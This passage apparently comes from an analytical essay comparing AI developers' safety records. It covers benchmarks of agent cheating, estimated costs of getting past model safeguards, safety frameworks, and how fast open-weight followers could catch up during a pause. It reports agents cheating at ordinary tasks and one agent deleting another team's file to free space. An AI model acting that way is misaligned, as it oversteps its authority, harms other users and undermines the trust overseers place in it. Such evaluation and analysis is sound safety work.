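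Other groups test the models themselves. The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It runs models on 17 benchmarks and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats at ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8%.

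*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks:

| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable way past the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
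| Grok 4.5 | Under $300, and $24 in its weakest area |

Google looks much worse in these tests than in the index, where it got the same risk-assessment grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can have a detailed framework and a large safety research program and still sell a model with weak protections, which is a reason not to sort developers into careful leaders and careless followers. None of these tests measures takeover risk directly. Measuring cheating comes closest, because it shows how far a model will depart from what its users intended. But customers also dislike cheating, so companies have commercial reasons to reduce it.

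### What the lowest-ranked companies publish

xAI is the only one of the five lowest-ranked companies on METR's list of twelve developers with published safety frameworks. Its framework describes some threats and sets some thresholds, but names nobody with the authority to act on them and has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The reviewers also found no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company does publish some of the standing instructions it gives its models.

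The other four have no published framework, though they differ in other ways:

| Company | What the institute credited | What it found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Answering the survey; some safety research; protections for internal use; letting outside testers publish freely | A governance structure; a whistleblower policy; a strategy beyond deferring to the government |
| Alibaba Cloud | Disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave; safety work by both its model team and its security team | A governance structure; a whistleblower policy; a strategy beyond deferring to the government |
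| DeepSeek | In 2025, employees speaking more openly about frontier risks and helping to set standards | In 2025, even system cards and basic safety tests; in 2026, any progress worth listing |
| Mistral | No progress worth listing | Any strategy for keeping control of its models; its leaders often dismiss the risk |

Chinese companies are also subject to national rules that a Western reader of their websites would miss. They must register algorithms, assess security before release and label generated content, and they can be fined up to 5% of turnover for violations. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules to make the comparison fairer. But no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. Chinese law therefore requires something like the everyday safety program in Cotra's Magma scenario, but leaves precautions against takeover to the companies.

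Cotra may have been too generous to some developers. She assumed companies would work hard on everyday safety, but xAI and Mistral both got an F for current harms. Mistral did poorly on safety benchmarks. The reviewers also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors, which Magma, the hypothetical company in Cotra's scenario, would have regarded as a serious failure.

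The index also omits Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model that anyone can download. However, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and 14 other open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests drawn from real conversations, running each request five times in an isolated environment. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4%, the second-lowest rate, while MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%.

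Arena has not yet tested closed models in the same way. Gray Swan has tested both open-weight and closed models, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the open-weight models did worst. A low compliance rate is also less reassuring for a model people can download, because they can retrain it to stop refusing and its developer cannot withdraw it.

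### How soon followers could catch up

A careless company can set the level of caution for the field only if it is close enough to overtake the careful ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Followers may find it easier to match the leaders on popular benchmarks than on the abilities that worry governments.

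Raschka's figure understates the distance to the models that leading companies use internally. In November, Anthropic's best internal model was nearly seven points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index. That is about three months of progress at the recent rate of a little over two points a month. By this rough estimate, Kimi was about six months behind the best model available to Anthropic's employees.

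Suppose that the leaders all stop just short of a dangerous level of capability while a follower is L months behind. If the follower continues at a fraction s of the leaders' former pace, it reaches the leaders' level after

L ÷ s months.

With L = 6, a follower that keeps up the full pace needs six months to catch up, and one that manages half that pace needs a year. The slower pace is plausible if followers depend on copying the leaders' methods or training on answers from the leaders' models, because a pause would leave them with less to copy. Followers might also speed up, for instance by hiring impatient researchers from the companies that had paused.

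By this estimate, a leader could pause for several months without letting the best open-weight developer overtake it, and Anthropic's six-week delay is well within that limit. A pause of several years would need an agreement that included the followers, or some way of slowing them down. What the leaders did with the time would also matter a great deal. Karnofsky imagined Magma having six months to two years for special measures, and the lower end of that range is about what the leaders have.

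But if Anthropic alone paused, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which rank second and third for safety, would probably take the lead first, rather than the companies at the bottom of the index. xAI is a possible exception among the low-ranked companies, since FAR.AI included Grok 4.5 among the four leading models it tested. If xAI is nearly level with the leaders, a careless developer is already close enough behind them for Cotra's argument to hold.

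### Whether followers lower the leaders' standards

The clearest sign that followers influence the leaders is in the leaders' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have safety policies that take rivals' behavior into account. One reviewer for the index thought all the developers had the same weakness, because none has to apply its rules strictly when competitors don't. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company specified what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

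A company might have weakened its promises anyway and used competitors as an excuse. The public evidence can't rule this out, because the revised policy would look the same either way. It would be stronger evidence of competitive pressure if a company released a model with weaker safeguards and cited a particular rival's release as the reason. OpenAI, which would have to acknowledge such a change publicly, instead strengthened its safeguards for Astra.

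The leading developers' actual safeguards against misuse haven't fallen to the level of the weakest. In FAR.AI's tests, Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections held up far better than xAI's. In the index, the gap between Anthropic and xAI grew from 1.4 points in 2024 to 2.0 in July 2026. If careless companies pushed the others down to their level, these differences should be shrinking.

However, Cotra's critics have an easier case on safeguards against misuse, because customers and governments ask for them. On precautions against takeover, the leading developers are much closer to the rest. Anthropic's B+ in information sharing is far above Mistral's D−, but grades in existential safety range only from D+ to F.

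Cotra's version of the claim could also hold even if the leading developers stayed careful, because a single careless developer could reach the dangerous level soon after a careful one had stopped. Raising the weakest developers' safety standards would therefore reduce the risk more than further improvements by the leaders. This looks feasible for misuse, at least, because FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard entirely from defenses that other developers already use. Illinois now has a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. Such laws can reach companies that do business in the jurisdictions that pass them, but they do little about a model that someone has already downloaded.
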